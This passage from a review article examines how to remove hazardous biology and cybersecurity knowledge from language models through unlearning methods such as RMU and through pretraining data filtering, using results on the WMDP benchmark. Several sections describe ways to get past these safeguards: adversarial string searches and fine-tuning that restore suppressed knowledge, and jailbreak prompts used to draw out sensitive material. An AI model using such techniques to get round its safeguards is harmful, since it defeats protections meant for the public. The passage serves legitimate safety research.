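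Further tests can rule out some of these explanations. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned that filtering might have left their model with too few multiple-choice examples, so they trained the filtered and unfiltered models on almost 99,000 more, after screening out biology terms. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, and the filtered model remained well behind. Lack of knowledge is therefore the most likely reason for its lower score.

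Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstated how well a method had worked. They recommend having models write free-form answers as well.

### WMDP in the research of 2026

Researchers still use WMDP despite these problems. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used WMDP or TOFU, a dataset of invented authors. Some relied on WMDP alone, although Li and colleagues had warned that this could give a false sense of safety. Fan and colleagues call WMDP the most popular test of unlearning methods. In November 2026 Wang and colleagues used it as one of their two main tests, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, listed it among three widely adopted benchmarks.

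A result "on WMDP" can come from different experiments. Wang and colleagues trained on the forget corpora and tested on the questions, as Li and colleagues intended. *EvoMU* (2026) and *GROM* (2026) use WMDP's biology questions as the forget set and measure success by the drop in accuracy on them. This avoids any mismatch between corpus and test, but a model can then do well by unlearning those particular questions while keeping the related knowledge. Li and colleagues had separated the documents from the questions to prevent this.

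The main WMDP results of Zhang and colleagues cover physics, law and economics, harmless subjects that Li and colleagues included for practice, rather than weapons. Their method reduced Zephyr-7B's economics score from 60% to 14%. They count a lower score as better, but random guessing would score about 25%. At 14%, the model may still be able to identify many of the right answers but select others, or the edit may have disrupted how it chooses between options. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating 25% as the ideal score.

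Researchers can also end up designing a method around the details of a public test. Thaker and colleagues examined a method that used a classifier to recognise hazardous questions and then scrambled the model's input. The classifier was trained on test questions instead of the forget corpus. The testing software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the harmless subjects generally had "college" in their names while the hazardous ones did not. The classifier had learned to detect that word. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

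## Unlearning experiments that compare forget corpora

A fall in a WMDP score has several possible causes. An experimenter can narrow them down by changing only the forget documents and keeping the questions, the model and the training method fixed. If a corpus chosen by experts works much better than one chosen with little care, the experts' judgement about what is hazardous is affecting the model. That judgement probably isn't affecting the model if almost any text on the topic works as well. Most of these experiments include RMU, the method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP, so their results depend partly on how RMU uses the forget documents.

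### How RMU treats a forget document

RMU uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen while training changes the other. Write $M_0(t)$ for the frozen copy's activations at one chosen layer when it reads the token $t$, and $M_\theta(t)$ for the activations of the copy in training. The loss on the forget documents is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x_f|}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

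Here $|x_f|$ is the number of tokens in a forget document and $u$ is a random direction that the computer draws once, before training. The number $c$ sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and the double bars measure distance. The loss is smallest when every token of every forget document produces the same meaningless activations, $c\,u$. The loss on the retain documents penalises any change from the original model:

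$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x_r|}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly training favors keeping knowledge. It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters. The later layers then receive meaningless activations, and the model often writes gibberish.

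CUT, the keyword-based first version of the method, pushed the activations towards $M_0(x_f) + c\,h(k)$ instead, where $h(k)$ is the direction from "expert" to "novice" for the keyword $k$. Li and colleagues expected this direction to be more precise than a generic one like RMU's.

Their practice runs on harmless subjects can be roughly compared, because both versions used the same MMLU questions. After the model unlearned law, its score on jurisprudence was 32% with CUT and 37% with RMU. After it unlearned economics, its score on econometrics was 37% with CUT and 41% with RMU. CUT did better only when the model unlearned physics, where mathematics fell from 35% to 34%, compared with 29% for RMU. The two methods ran with different settings, so small gaps mean little, but naming the target did not consistently protect neighbouring subjects.

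RMU's forget loss gives every token in a forget document the same target, even words like "the", so it doesn't distinguish dangerous sentences from harmless ones. The model can satisfy both the forget and retain losses by learning any feature that separates the two sets of documents. When the forget documents are virology papers and the retain documents are encyclopedia articles, the model can separate them by virology vocabulary alone.

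### What the 2024 experiments removed

In the later version of their paper, Li and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64 → 31 | 44 → 28 | 58 → 57 |
| Yi-34B | 75 → 31 | 50 → 29 | 73 → 71 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75 → 34 | 52 → 31 | 68 → 67 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Li and colleagues ran three of them with the same documents, and none brought Zephyr's biology score below 43%, although all three reduced the model's general knowledge much more.

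The overall MMLU score hides most of the damage to virology and computer security, though. Virology supplies only 166 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, and computer security supplies 100. Zephyr lost 26 points on the first and 20 on the second, which lowers its overall score by only

$$\frac{166 \times 26 + 100 \times 20}{14{,}042} \approx 0.45 \text{ points}$$

After unlearning with RMU, all three models scored no higher on MMLU's harmless virology questions than on the WMDP biology questions, so RMU impaired knowledge outside the boundary the experts had drawn. A developer who watched only the overall MMLU score would hardly notice that a model had lost a subject.

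Li and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the lost knowledge. They took one question from each field and reworded it so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make the model answer. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps. On a version unlearned with CUT, the search had yielded only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

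Two questions are very few, and a stronger attack did better. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* applied an improved version of the same search to Zephyr after RMU, and the model's biology score rose from 31% to 52%. The rise recovered well over half of what the model had lost, so at least some of the knowledge was still there.

### The test on withheld questions

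Li and colleagues used the 122 withheld biology questions to test the proxy directly. If unlearning yellow knowledge also removes more dangerous knowledge, a model's score on these questions should fall along with its score on the public ones. Zephyr-7B's scores on both sets fell with CUT and with RMU, and Yi-34B's fell with CUT.

This is the only experiment in the paper that measures anything more hazardous than the proxy, and it is weak evidence. The same group wrote both sets for the same benchmark, in the same four-option format and on adjacent topics. The withheld questions are the ones reviewers flagged, so they probably lie just beyond the boundary. The papers behind them may well be in the forget corpus too, in which case the model unlearned their content directly, not through the proxy. With only 122 questions, a score of 31% also has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

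The result may also have a simpler explanation than the proxy argument, which is that RMU disrupted the model's answers to almost any specialised question about viruses. Accuracy on MMLU's harmless virology questions also fell to about chance in Zephyr. If the disruption was that broad, accuracy on the sensitive questions would have fallen whether or not their content depended on the public material. A more informative experiment would use a method that leaves harmless virology intact and check whether accuracy on the withheld questions still falls. It would also include questions from another team and ask the model to write its answers instead of choosing them.

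### How few documents are enough

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* notes that the standard RMU run uses only the first 600 papers in the biology forget corpus, so most of the corpus was not used to produce the main results.

The researchers then tried random subsets of the forget set on Zephyr-7B. With 5% of the documents, RMU lowered the biology score to 28%, compared with 31% for the full set, and MMLU was less than one point lower. The cybersecurity score was 27% with the 5% subset and 26% with the full set. A small subset needs more training to have this effect, and 1% of the biology documents required more than 70 passes. Three methods more elaborate than random selection, such as taking the documents the model had memorised best, did no better once the researchers allowed for chance variation.

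A likely explanation is that RMU relies on something the documents have in common. Training on keywords alone had most of the same effect, which supports this. It is less likely that the papers repeat one another so much that a few of them cover the field, because a few documents can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions on pandemic pathogens, gene therapy vectors and past weapons programmes. If the papers were that repetitive, a developer could manage with a small corpus, which is easier to check and guard.

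The forget corpus also contains passages that few people would call hazardous. One sample the researchers print discusses which bacteria cause most urinary infections and how those bacteria resist antibiotics, and another describes vaccine research. When the researchers gave the unlearned models the openings of these passages, every model continued with nonsense, including the one trained only on keywords.

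*RA$^2$* (2026) gives an example of how little it takes to trigger this failure. After RMU, a model could still say which pigment makes plants green. But when the same question came after a note saying that it was from a review of biosecurity policy and asked for no operational instructions, the model answered with a few words of gibberish. A variant of RMU with added training against attacks failed in the same way. This is a single question, but the model clearly still knew the answer, and the note contained no biology it needed to understand.

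Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU have few questions in which harmless content appears in a suspicious setting. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) proposes a more direct check on adjacent knowledge, in which the forget corpus determines what is tested. A language model takes keywords from each forget document and writes harmless open-ended questions around them. For example, a question about cooking might use a word from a passage about explosives. The experimenter then compares the answers before and after unlearning.

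A large corpus may still make unlearning harder to reverse. The coreset researchers took some models that had undergone unlearning with a different method, NPO, and trained them further on 600 unrelated examples of school mathematics or news. This brought back some of the lost biology and cybersecurity knowledge. In some runs, models that had unlearned a small subset of the corpus regained more of this knowledge, and faster, than those that had unlearned the full set.

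### Writing a corpus from the name of a domain

If the choice of documents matters so little, perhaps nobody has to choose them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a forget corpus from a single word or phrase, such as "biosecurity". The procedure has three steps:

1. The model names ten subdomains of the domain.
2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 800 bullet points.
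3. For each bullet point it writes five textbook chapters, 4,000 in all.

A program then splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget corpus. Zhu and colleagues added the subdomains, bullet points and audiences because a model that simply writes about "biosecurity" thousands of times tends to repeat itself.

They compared this textbook corpus with three others. The expert corpus came from WMDP. For the keyword corpus, GPT-4o-mini listed 20,000 short facts about the domain. The filtered corpus consisted of existing texts sorted by subject and covered a much broader field, either all of biology or computer science.

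Each corpus went through three unlearning methods. Besides RMU, these were Representation Rerouting (RR), which makes the activations on forget text unrelated to what they were before, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to write about the topic as a novice would. The retain set was always encyclopedia text. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B answered 67.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 71.0%. Afterwards they scored as follows:

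| Model and method | Expert | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral, RR | 28.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Mistral, ELM | 32.3 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 27.8 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3, RR | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 56.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

On Mistral, the textbook corpus nearly matched the expert corpus, and with RMU their scores were identical. On Llama 3 with RMU, the textbook corpus removed about half as much knowledge as the expert corpus. The keyword corpus was clearly the weakest, and with RMU on Llama 3 it had no effect. This is some evidence against the idea that only topic vocabulary matters, since the keyword corpus's short facts about biosecurity presumably contain plenty of it.

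The filtered corpus often lowered the WMDP score as far as the textbook corpus did, but it did much more damage to other biology knowledge. With RR, it lowered Mistral's score on college biology from 73% to 25%, which is chance. Because the filtered corpus covered all of biology, the model forgot biology in general, including the material in the WMDP questions.

To combine forgetting and damage in one number, Zhu and colleagues defined a utility

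$$\mathcal{U} = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in the WMDP score and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. A higher utility is better. A model that starts at 67.5%, falls to chance on WMDP and loses nothing else would get about 31. Averaged over the six combinations of model and method, the expert corpus scored 22 in biology, the textbook 18, the filtered corpus 14 and the keyword corpus 9. In cybersecurity the textbook corpus came first with 17, ahead of the expert corpus with 15 and the keyword corpus with 14.

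These averages are approximate. Zhu and colleagues seem to have swapped the two models' MMLU scores in the biology runs with RMU. Their figures for general ability can be reproduced only by comparing each score with the other model's starting point. This doesn't affect the WMDP scores in the table.

### Damage to mathematics

CTFTime, the corpus of write-ups from hacking contests, was the worst of the cybersecurity corpora, with an average utility of 4. Its effect on school mathematics extended beyond Mistral and RMU. On Llama 3, the mathematics score fell from 75% to 2% with RMU, 7% with RR and 44% with ELM. With the textbook corpus, the score never fell below 71%.

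A contest write-up explains step by step how someone solved a technical puzzle, often with code and calculations. Unlike an encyclopedia article, it has much the same form as a worked solution to a mathematics problem. A model that learned to produce noise on step-by-step reasoning would satisfy both of RMU's losses and fail at arithmetic. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the result of one run with the expert cybersecurity corpus, which also contains working instructions and code. That run, which used RR on Mistral, did similar damage, reducing the mathematics score from 50% to 4%.

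The same problem could arise with any corpus of procedures. Instructions are the most obviously hazardous kind of text, and the WMDP team's rating rule selected for them in cybersecurity. But much useful text has the same form, so a developer who puts instructions in the forget corpus also needs a retain corpus that contains harmless instructions and worked solutions.

Neither corpus consistently did less damage to subjects closer to the target knowledge. Mistral scored 70% on college biology after RR with the expert corpus and 57% with the textbook corpus. Llama 3 scored higher with the textbook corpus (73%) than with the expert corpus (58%), though the textbook corpus also removed less of its WMDP knowledge. Scores on general computer security fell with both corpora. After RMU, Llama 3 dropped from 77% to 25% with the expert corpus and to 29% with the textbook corpus.

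### What a domain name can and cannot replace

A textbook corpus is practical because it costs little, can be ready quickly when a new concern arises, and contains nothing an attacker would want.

The sample sentences that Zhu and colleagues print are innocuous. One from the biosecurity corpus recommends working with indigenous peoples and local communities. Another, for younger readers, explains that tea is part of daily life in many Asian cultures and that people have different customs for staying healthy. Training on a corpus that includes such sentences cut Mistral's WMDP biology score by more than half.

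This result gives some support to the argument for proxies, which requires forgetting to spread from safer text to more dangerous knowledge. Here it spread from school-level text to specialist questions. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with the Harry Potter novels, where the target is easier to define. Machine-written chapters about the wizarding world worked better than excerpts from the novels, so a forget corpus evidently doesn't have to contain the text that its builders want a model to lose. After RMU with the excerpts, Llama 3 scored 37% on questions about the books, and its mathematics score fell from 75% to 21%. After RMU with the chapters, it scored 26% on the questions and 73% in mathematics.

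But the same result suggests that the experts' distinctions have little effect. The textbook corpus doesn't separate offensive from defensive knowledge, or specialised from introductory virology. "Biosecurity" usually means protection against biological threats, so much of the corpus concerns the defensive work that the WMDP team wanted models to keep. If training on defensive text can lower the score on offensive questions about as well as training on the experts' papers does, the method probably acts on the topic as a whole. Experts can still choose the topic, but their finer choices about which papers to include may not affect what the model unlearns.

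The results achieved with only a domain name also depended on the experts' questions. For each combination of model, method and corpus, Zhu and colleagues tried a range of settings, which for RMU meant 18 combinations, each with four random selections of forget text. They then reported the average of the three runs that did best on the utility measure. That measure depends on the WMDP score, so they needed the experts' questions to identify the successful runs. A developer removing a new domain would have no such questions and would have to guess how strongly to apply the method. On Llama 3, where the results varied widely, a bad guess could leave most of the knowledge in place.

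The three-step procedure mattered less than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues removed the steps one at a time until GPT-4o-mini was just writing 5,000 chapters about the domain. Average utility fell from 18 to 14 in biology but stayed at 17 in cybersecurity. With RMU, the simplest version removed more biology knowledge than the full one. Mistral's score fell to 25% instead of 31%, and Llama 3's to 41% instead of 49%.

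A cheap substitute for experts would be most useful for chemistry and nuclear weapons, because WMDP has no forget corpus for either, but Zhu and colleagues did not test these fields. "Chemistry" would be far too broad as a domain name, and with a narrower phrase such as "chemical weapons", it is unclear how much ordinary chemistry the model would also lose.

### Later comparisons

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in January 2026 and added a forget corpus written by the target model. One reason to use such a corpus is that the model should mostly write what it knows. Kim and colleagues found that unlearning causes broad damage when the forget set contains things the model doesn't know. Facts the model knows only weakly can have a similar effect, since they can still cause large changes to the weights when there is little left to remove.

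In BiForget, a procedure by Xu and colleagues, the model first lists points about the domain and then writes questions, answers and short explanations about them. Two kinds of probing follow, with 1,000 samples each. One uses jailbreak prompts to draw out material that the model would normally withhold. The other keeps answers that the model produces with unusual confidence, which suggests that it has memorised them. The procedure stops when new text adds little variety. The resulting biology corpus has 9,196 chunks, compared with 24,453 in the expert corpus.

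With RMU on Llama 3 8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Forget corpus | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 47 | 64 |
| Expert | 28 | 26 | 59 |
| Textbook | 33 | 27 | 45 |
| Filtered | 56 | 47 | 49 |
| Keyword | 70 | 38 | 62 |
| Self-written | 27 | 29 | 63 |

The self-written corpus removed as much biology knowledge as the expert one and did less damage. It was slightly worse in cybersecurity, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of that field. That weakness limits how well the model can describe what it should forget. The textbook corpus looks worse here than in the earlier study because it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 19 points.

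The two studies' results also differ in other places. Both used Llama 3, and Xu and colleagues took the textbook corpus from Zhu and colleagues, yet after RMU with that corpus the model scored 33% on WMDP biology in one study and 49% in the other. With ELM, the textbook corpus removed more than the expert one in Zhu and colleagues' study (45% against 57%) but far less in Xu and colleagues' study (60% against 32%). The difference between the studies presumably comes from training settings. It is as large as most of the differences between corpora, so a single comparison can't establish that one corpus is better than another.

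It is also unclear how to judge a corpus without running the unlearning. Xu and colleagues measured relevance by how close a corpus is to its domain keyword in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are near one another. By this measure, the experts' biology papers are less relevant to biosecurity than the machine-written textbook. Zhu and colleagues asked two language models which of two samples was more relevant to the domain, and the models usually chose the textbook. Both tests favour text that resembles the domain's name. A paper on how a particular virus enters cells may never mention biosecurity, but an expert might still consider it more important to remove than the textbook.

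Expert corpora remain in common use, but their format limits which methods researchers can test on them. Wang and colleagues had to leave several methods out of their WMDP comparison because those methods need forget data written as dialogue, and the WMDP corpora are plain documents. A machine-written corpus could take whatever form a method requires.

Self-written corpora may themselves be hazardous, a problem that proxies were meant to avoid. The jailbreak stage elicits and saves the most sensitive material a model will produce. That material is probably of little use to an attacker if it comes from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, but a leading model of 2026 might produce a hazardous collection that the developer would have to guard as carefully as one compiled by experts.

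## Experiments that remove the target before training

An unlearning experiment tests both the experimenters' choice of documents and the effect of their method on a finished model. The conflicting results for the textbook corpus suggest that the method's settings can matter as much as the documents. Researchers can avoid this problem by training two models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the data without the target documents. The second model has never read those documents, so if it fails a question about them, the cause can't be noise hiding intact knowledge.

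Write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the documents that a definition of hazardous knowledge picks out, and $A(\cdot)$ for the test score of a model trained on a given set of documents. The effect of the definition is

$$\Delta(F) = A(D) - A\big((D \setminus F)\cup R\big)$$

where $R$ is other text that replaces the removed documents, so that both models read the same amount. A good definition gives a large $\Delta$ on hazardous questions and a $\Delta$ near zero on everything else.

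Since a filter has to find every relevant document, the experiment tests a rule for sorting text instead of a sample.

Such experiments are expensive, which limits how many definitions researchers can compare. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were done under a computing contract worth $476,000. Most teams train small models and often train each version only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

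### A filter built from the WMDP papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from a web dataset of about 410 million documents, and a final stage of 50 billion tokens included more scientific writing. To define a rule that a computer could apply to all of this text, the team started from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget corpus and the matching set of general biology papers.

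The team used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the forget papers, and then to check whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team discarded terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them goes to a second stage, where a much smaller model estimates how likely the document is to contain the target knowledge. The team trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents.

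The forget corpus is almost entirely research papers, but the same knowledge might appear online in a lecture or a news story. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, articles and exams, and added the rewritten versions to the classifier's training data. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama 3.3 had labelled.

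The researchers then compared two main filters. The strong filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the web dataset and 9.36% of the final-stage documents. The weak filter treated the web dataset the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Running the whole pipeline added less than 1% to training compute.

The strong filter removed about 34 million web documents, or 1,400 for every paper in the forget corpus. The experts who chose the papers never saw these documents, most of which probably contain nothing the experts would have wanted to remove. Llama 3.3 found the target knowledge in only about 11% of the flagged web documents it labelled. If that sample is typical, the target makes up roughly 1% of the web dataset, and the other 7% or so that the filter removed is harmless text that shares the target's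 vocabulary. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a precision of 44% for the blocklist, which is higher because more than a third of the documents in the test that produced it were hazardous.

The classifier's threshold also strongly affects what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weak filter removes a document even if the classifier gives it a low score. They also trained a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the web dataset. That is a ninth of what the strong filter removed, although both filters came from the same experts' papers. The team released this model but left it out of their main tests.

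### What the filtered models lost and kept

On all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 53%, the model trained with the strong filter scored 40%, and the model trained with the weak filter scored 41%. The table gives results on MMLU and on the two versions of the WMDP biology test that guard against guessing from the answer options. "Both stages" means that the classifier reviewed what the blocklist had flagged.

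| Filter on web data | Filter on final stage | WMDP biology, robust subset | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43 | 36 | 45 |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35 | 24 | 43 |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Both stages | 34 | 27 | 45 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35 | 26 | 44 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 37 | 25 | 43 |

Every filter brought the model's accuracy close to chance when the answer options weren't shown. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many final-stage documents as the weak one, but did better on only one of the two tests. The extra documents may have taught the model little that WMDP covers, or the differences may be random.

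General ability held up well. MMLU scores fell by at most two points, and averages over four general tests stayed within two points of the unfiltered model's. But O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with MMLU's high school and college biology questions and left out virology, because its topics overlap with WMDP's. RMU did its worst damage in virology, so these results can't show whether a filtered model can still teach a student about viruses.

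The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, the approach behind Representation Rerouting. The two methods lowered the WMDP score about equally well. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained their biology knowledge, but the filtered models did not. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had only suppressed knowledge that filtering had kept out of the weights. Deliberate retraining on the relevant biology is a harder test. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of it as models with earlier safeguards, but O'Brien and colleagues consider that amount modest in absolute terms.

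Filtering didn't stop models from using hazardous text in their prompts. For an open-book test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts in the forget corpus, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtered models, like the unfiltered model, did well when the prompt included the abstract. The filter had removed facts but left the general ability to read technical biology. Adding circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract, but no defence worked when the researchers combined retraining with the open-book prompt.

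O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the uplift may be small. It may be larger for someone who can find a paper but can't understand it. They also suggest that this weakness could be useful in closed models, because a developer could connect approved users to a restricted database and give everyone else the same model without it.

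O'Brien and colleagues expected that false information about biological threats would suppress the knowledge further, so they had Claude rewrite the forget corpus with errors and mixed the result into the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores instead. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, part of the score reflects familiarity with the topic, and removing a topic's vocabulary could lower the score even if the removed text contained none of the answers.

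### Anthropic's six definitions of harmful text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of defining the target. Their team at Anthropic wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried six methods of scoring a document:

- A small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless examples.
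- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a prompt containing a constitution, which is a written set of rules for what counts as harmful.
- A "canary" model that they fine-tuned on harmful documents.
- A canary model that had harmful documents in its prompt instead.
- A very cheap classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words.
- A list of names that call for extra caution, which scores a document by how densely they appear in it.

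The canary methods define harm without rules or a list. If $\ell_{\text{base}}(x)$ is an ordinary model's loss on document $x$ and $\ell_{\text{canary}}(x)$ is the canary's, the score is in essence

$$s(x) = \ell_{\text{base}}(x) - \ell_{\text{canary}}(x)$$

A high score means training on harmful documents makes this one much easier to predict. The definition then depends entirely on which documents the canary was trained on, as with the choice of documents in a forget corpus.

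Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered MMLU chemistry and biology questions to make the harmless half, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions to make the harmful half. They ranked the classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags):

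$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude with the constitution scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. This comparison excluded the name list because the list covers only specific harms.

Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team used the small model for that. They then separately tested adding Claude as a second step and adding the name list. The list made no consistent difference. Adding Claude made the filter fail, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering.

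If the second step only rechecked documents that the first had flagged, it could only put documents back, so a weaker effect would be unsurprising. A rise above the unfiltered model is more surprising and may be partly chance. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations: real web pages differ from the model-written answers in their test, and harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, so that a classifier learns it better from labelled examples. The second explanation would be a problem for anyone who wants a definition that outsiders can check, because they can't read and criticise a boundary learned from examples as they can a written constitution.

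With the small model alone, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction. Since guessing gives 25%, they count only the margin above that:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

This is a fair way to state the result, but the margin was small even before filtering. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after. Chen and colleagues report each score with an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44% of the margin. They also chose this filtering threshold from several after seeing the results, which tends to overstate its effect. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of the margin on the biology questions, from a model that knew much more.

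The filter didn't significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, code, prose or the harmless chemistry and biology questions. But WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, so the experiment can't show whether the filter worked on those two parts of its target. The team also read a sample of flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of material the filter was meant to remove. That checks for false alarms, but finding harmful documents that the filter missed would require reading unflagged ones too.

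### Tokens instead of documents

Both teams removed whole documents, although a dangerous passage may take up only a few lines of a document. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which quoted a little French, and users could later get basic French out of the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses this example to argue for removing individual tokens.

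The researchers chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for the target and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried two kinds of token filtering. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder also replaces the token in the input. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but it may let the model learn something about medicine from the context.

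To compare token filtering with document filtering fairly, the researchers varied each classifier's threshold so that it filtered between 3% and 50% of the text, and trained a model at every setting. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. In the largest models, token filtering left medical ability at the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

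These results are encouraging because medicine and biology overlap heavily, much as hazardous and harmless virology do. But medicine has its own vocabulary, so a classifier can often identify a medical word from the sentence around it. Weapons-relevant knowledge may consist of ordinary laboratory steps that are hazardous only in combination, in which case no single token would look hazardous. Finer filtering can follow a boundary more closely, but someone still has to decide which knowledge counts as weapons-relevant.

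Because labelling every token by hand would be impractical, the researchers labelled a sample using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features people can often interpret. They then used those labels to train classifiers that need little compute. Token classifiers could improve on weak labels, but document classifiers could not. Even with a poor classifier, lowering the threshold gave strong filtering, though it also removed more harmless text.

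The study also bears on Barez and colleagues' worry that a model may need dangerous knowledge to behave safely. The researchers taught their models to refuse medical questions, and the token-filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered one. A model can apparently recognise a subject well enough to refuse questions about it without knowing much about it.

### Removing a whole subject

*Beyond Data Filtering* defines its target using Wikipedia's classifier, which sorts articles into 64 topics. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, aimed to remove all knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped the articles labelled as biology, which contain 3.7% of the text. A strict filter also dropped those labelled as medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

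The strict filter removed more knowledge of biology than the weak one, so the neighbouring articles evidently contained some biology. It also removed more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. At any given level of knowledge in those subjects, however, the weak filter removed more biology. Widening a boundary to catch stray knowledge therefore clearly sacrifices knowledge of neighbouring subjects, even when the labels are simple and public.

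The researchers' own method keeps all the articles but confines knowledge of biology to the reserved weights, which they later remove. The resulting model had less knowledge of biology than either of the models trained on filtered data, and its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects fell between theirs. Reaching the same general ability took about 5% more computation than with ordinary training.

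An experiment with stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the target, helps explain the method's advantage. When the researchers deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million. Once the labelled text had made the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish went into those weights too. An incomplete definition weakens filtering much more, because a filtered model learns freely from whatever the filter misses.

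In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, each with its own removable module. They defined the subjects mostly by where a paper came from. Virology came from a biomedical archive, cybersecurity from a category of a preprint site, and nuclear physics partly from the US Department of Energy's research repository. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for specialised code. They also added general scientific papers, processed the same way, to the ordinary training data so that a model couldn't separate the subjects by format alone.

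When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, a model with ordinary filtering reached the level on the removed subjects that an unfiltered model reaches after 85% of its training. A model with its modules switched off reached the level that an unfiltered model reaches after 60%. Sorting by source takes little effort and needs no judgement about individual papers, but it treats all virology as hazardous. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to cleanly separate a target that overlaps heavily with knowledge worth keeping. They described the research as preliminary when they announced it, and Anthropic had not applied it to its production models.

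### Viral proteins sorted by taxonomy

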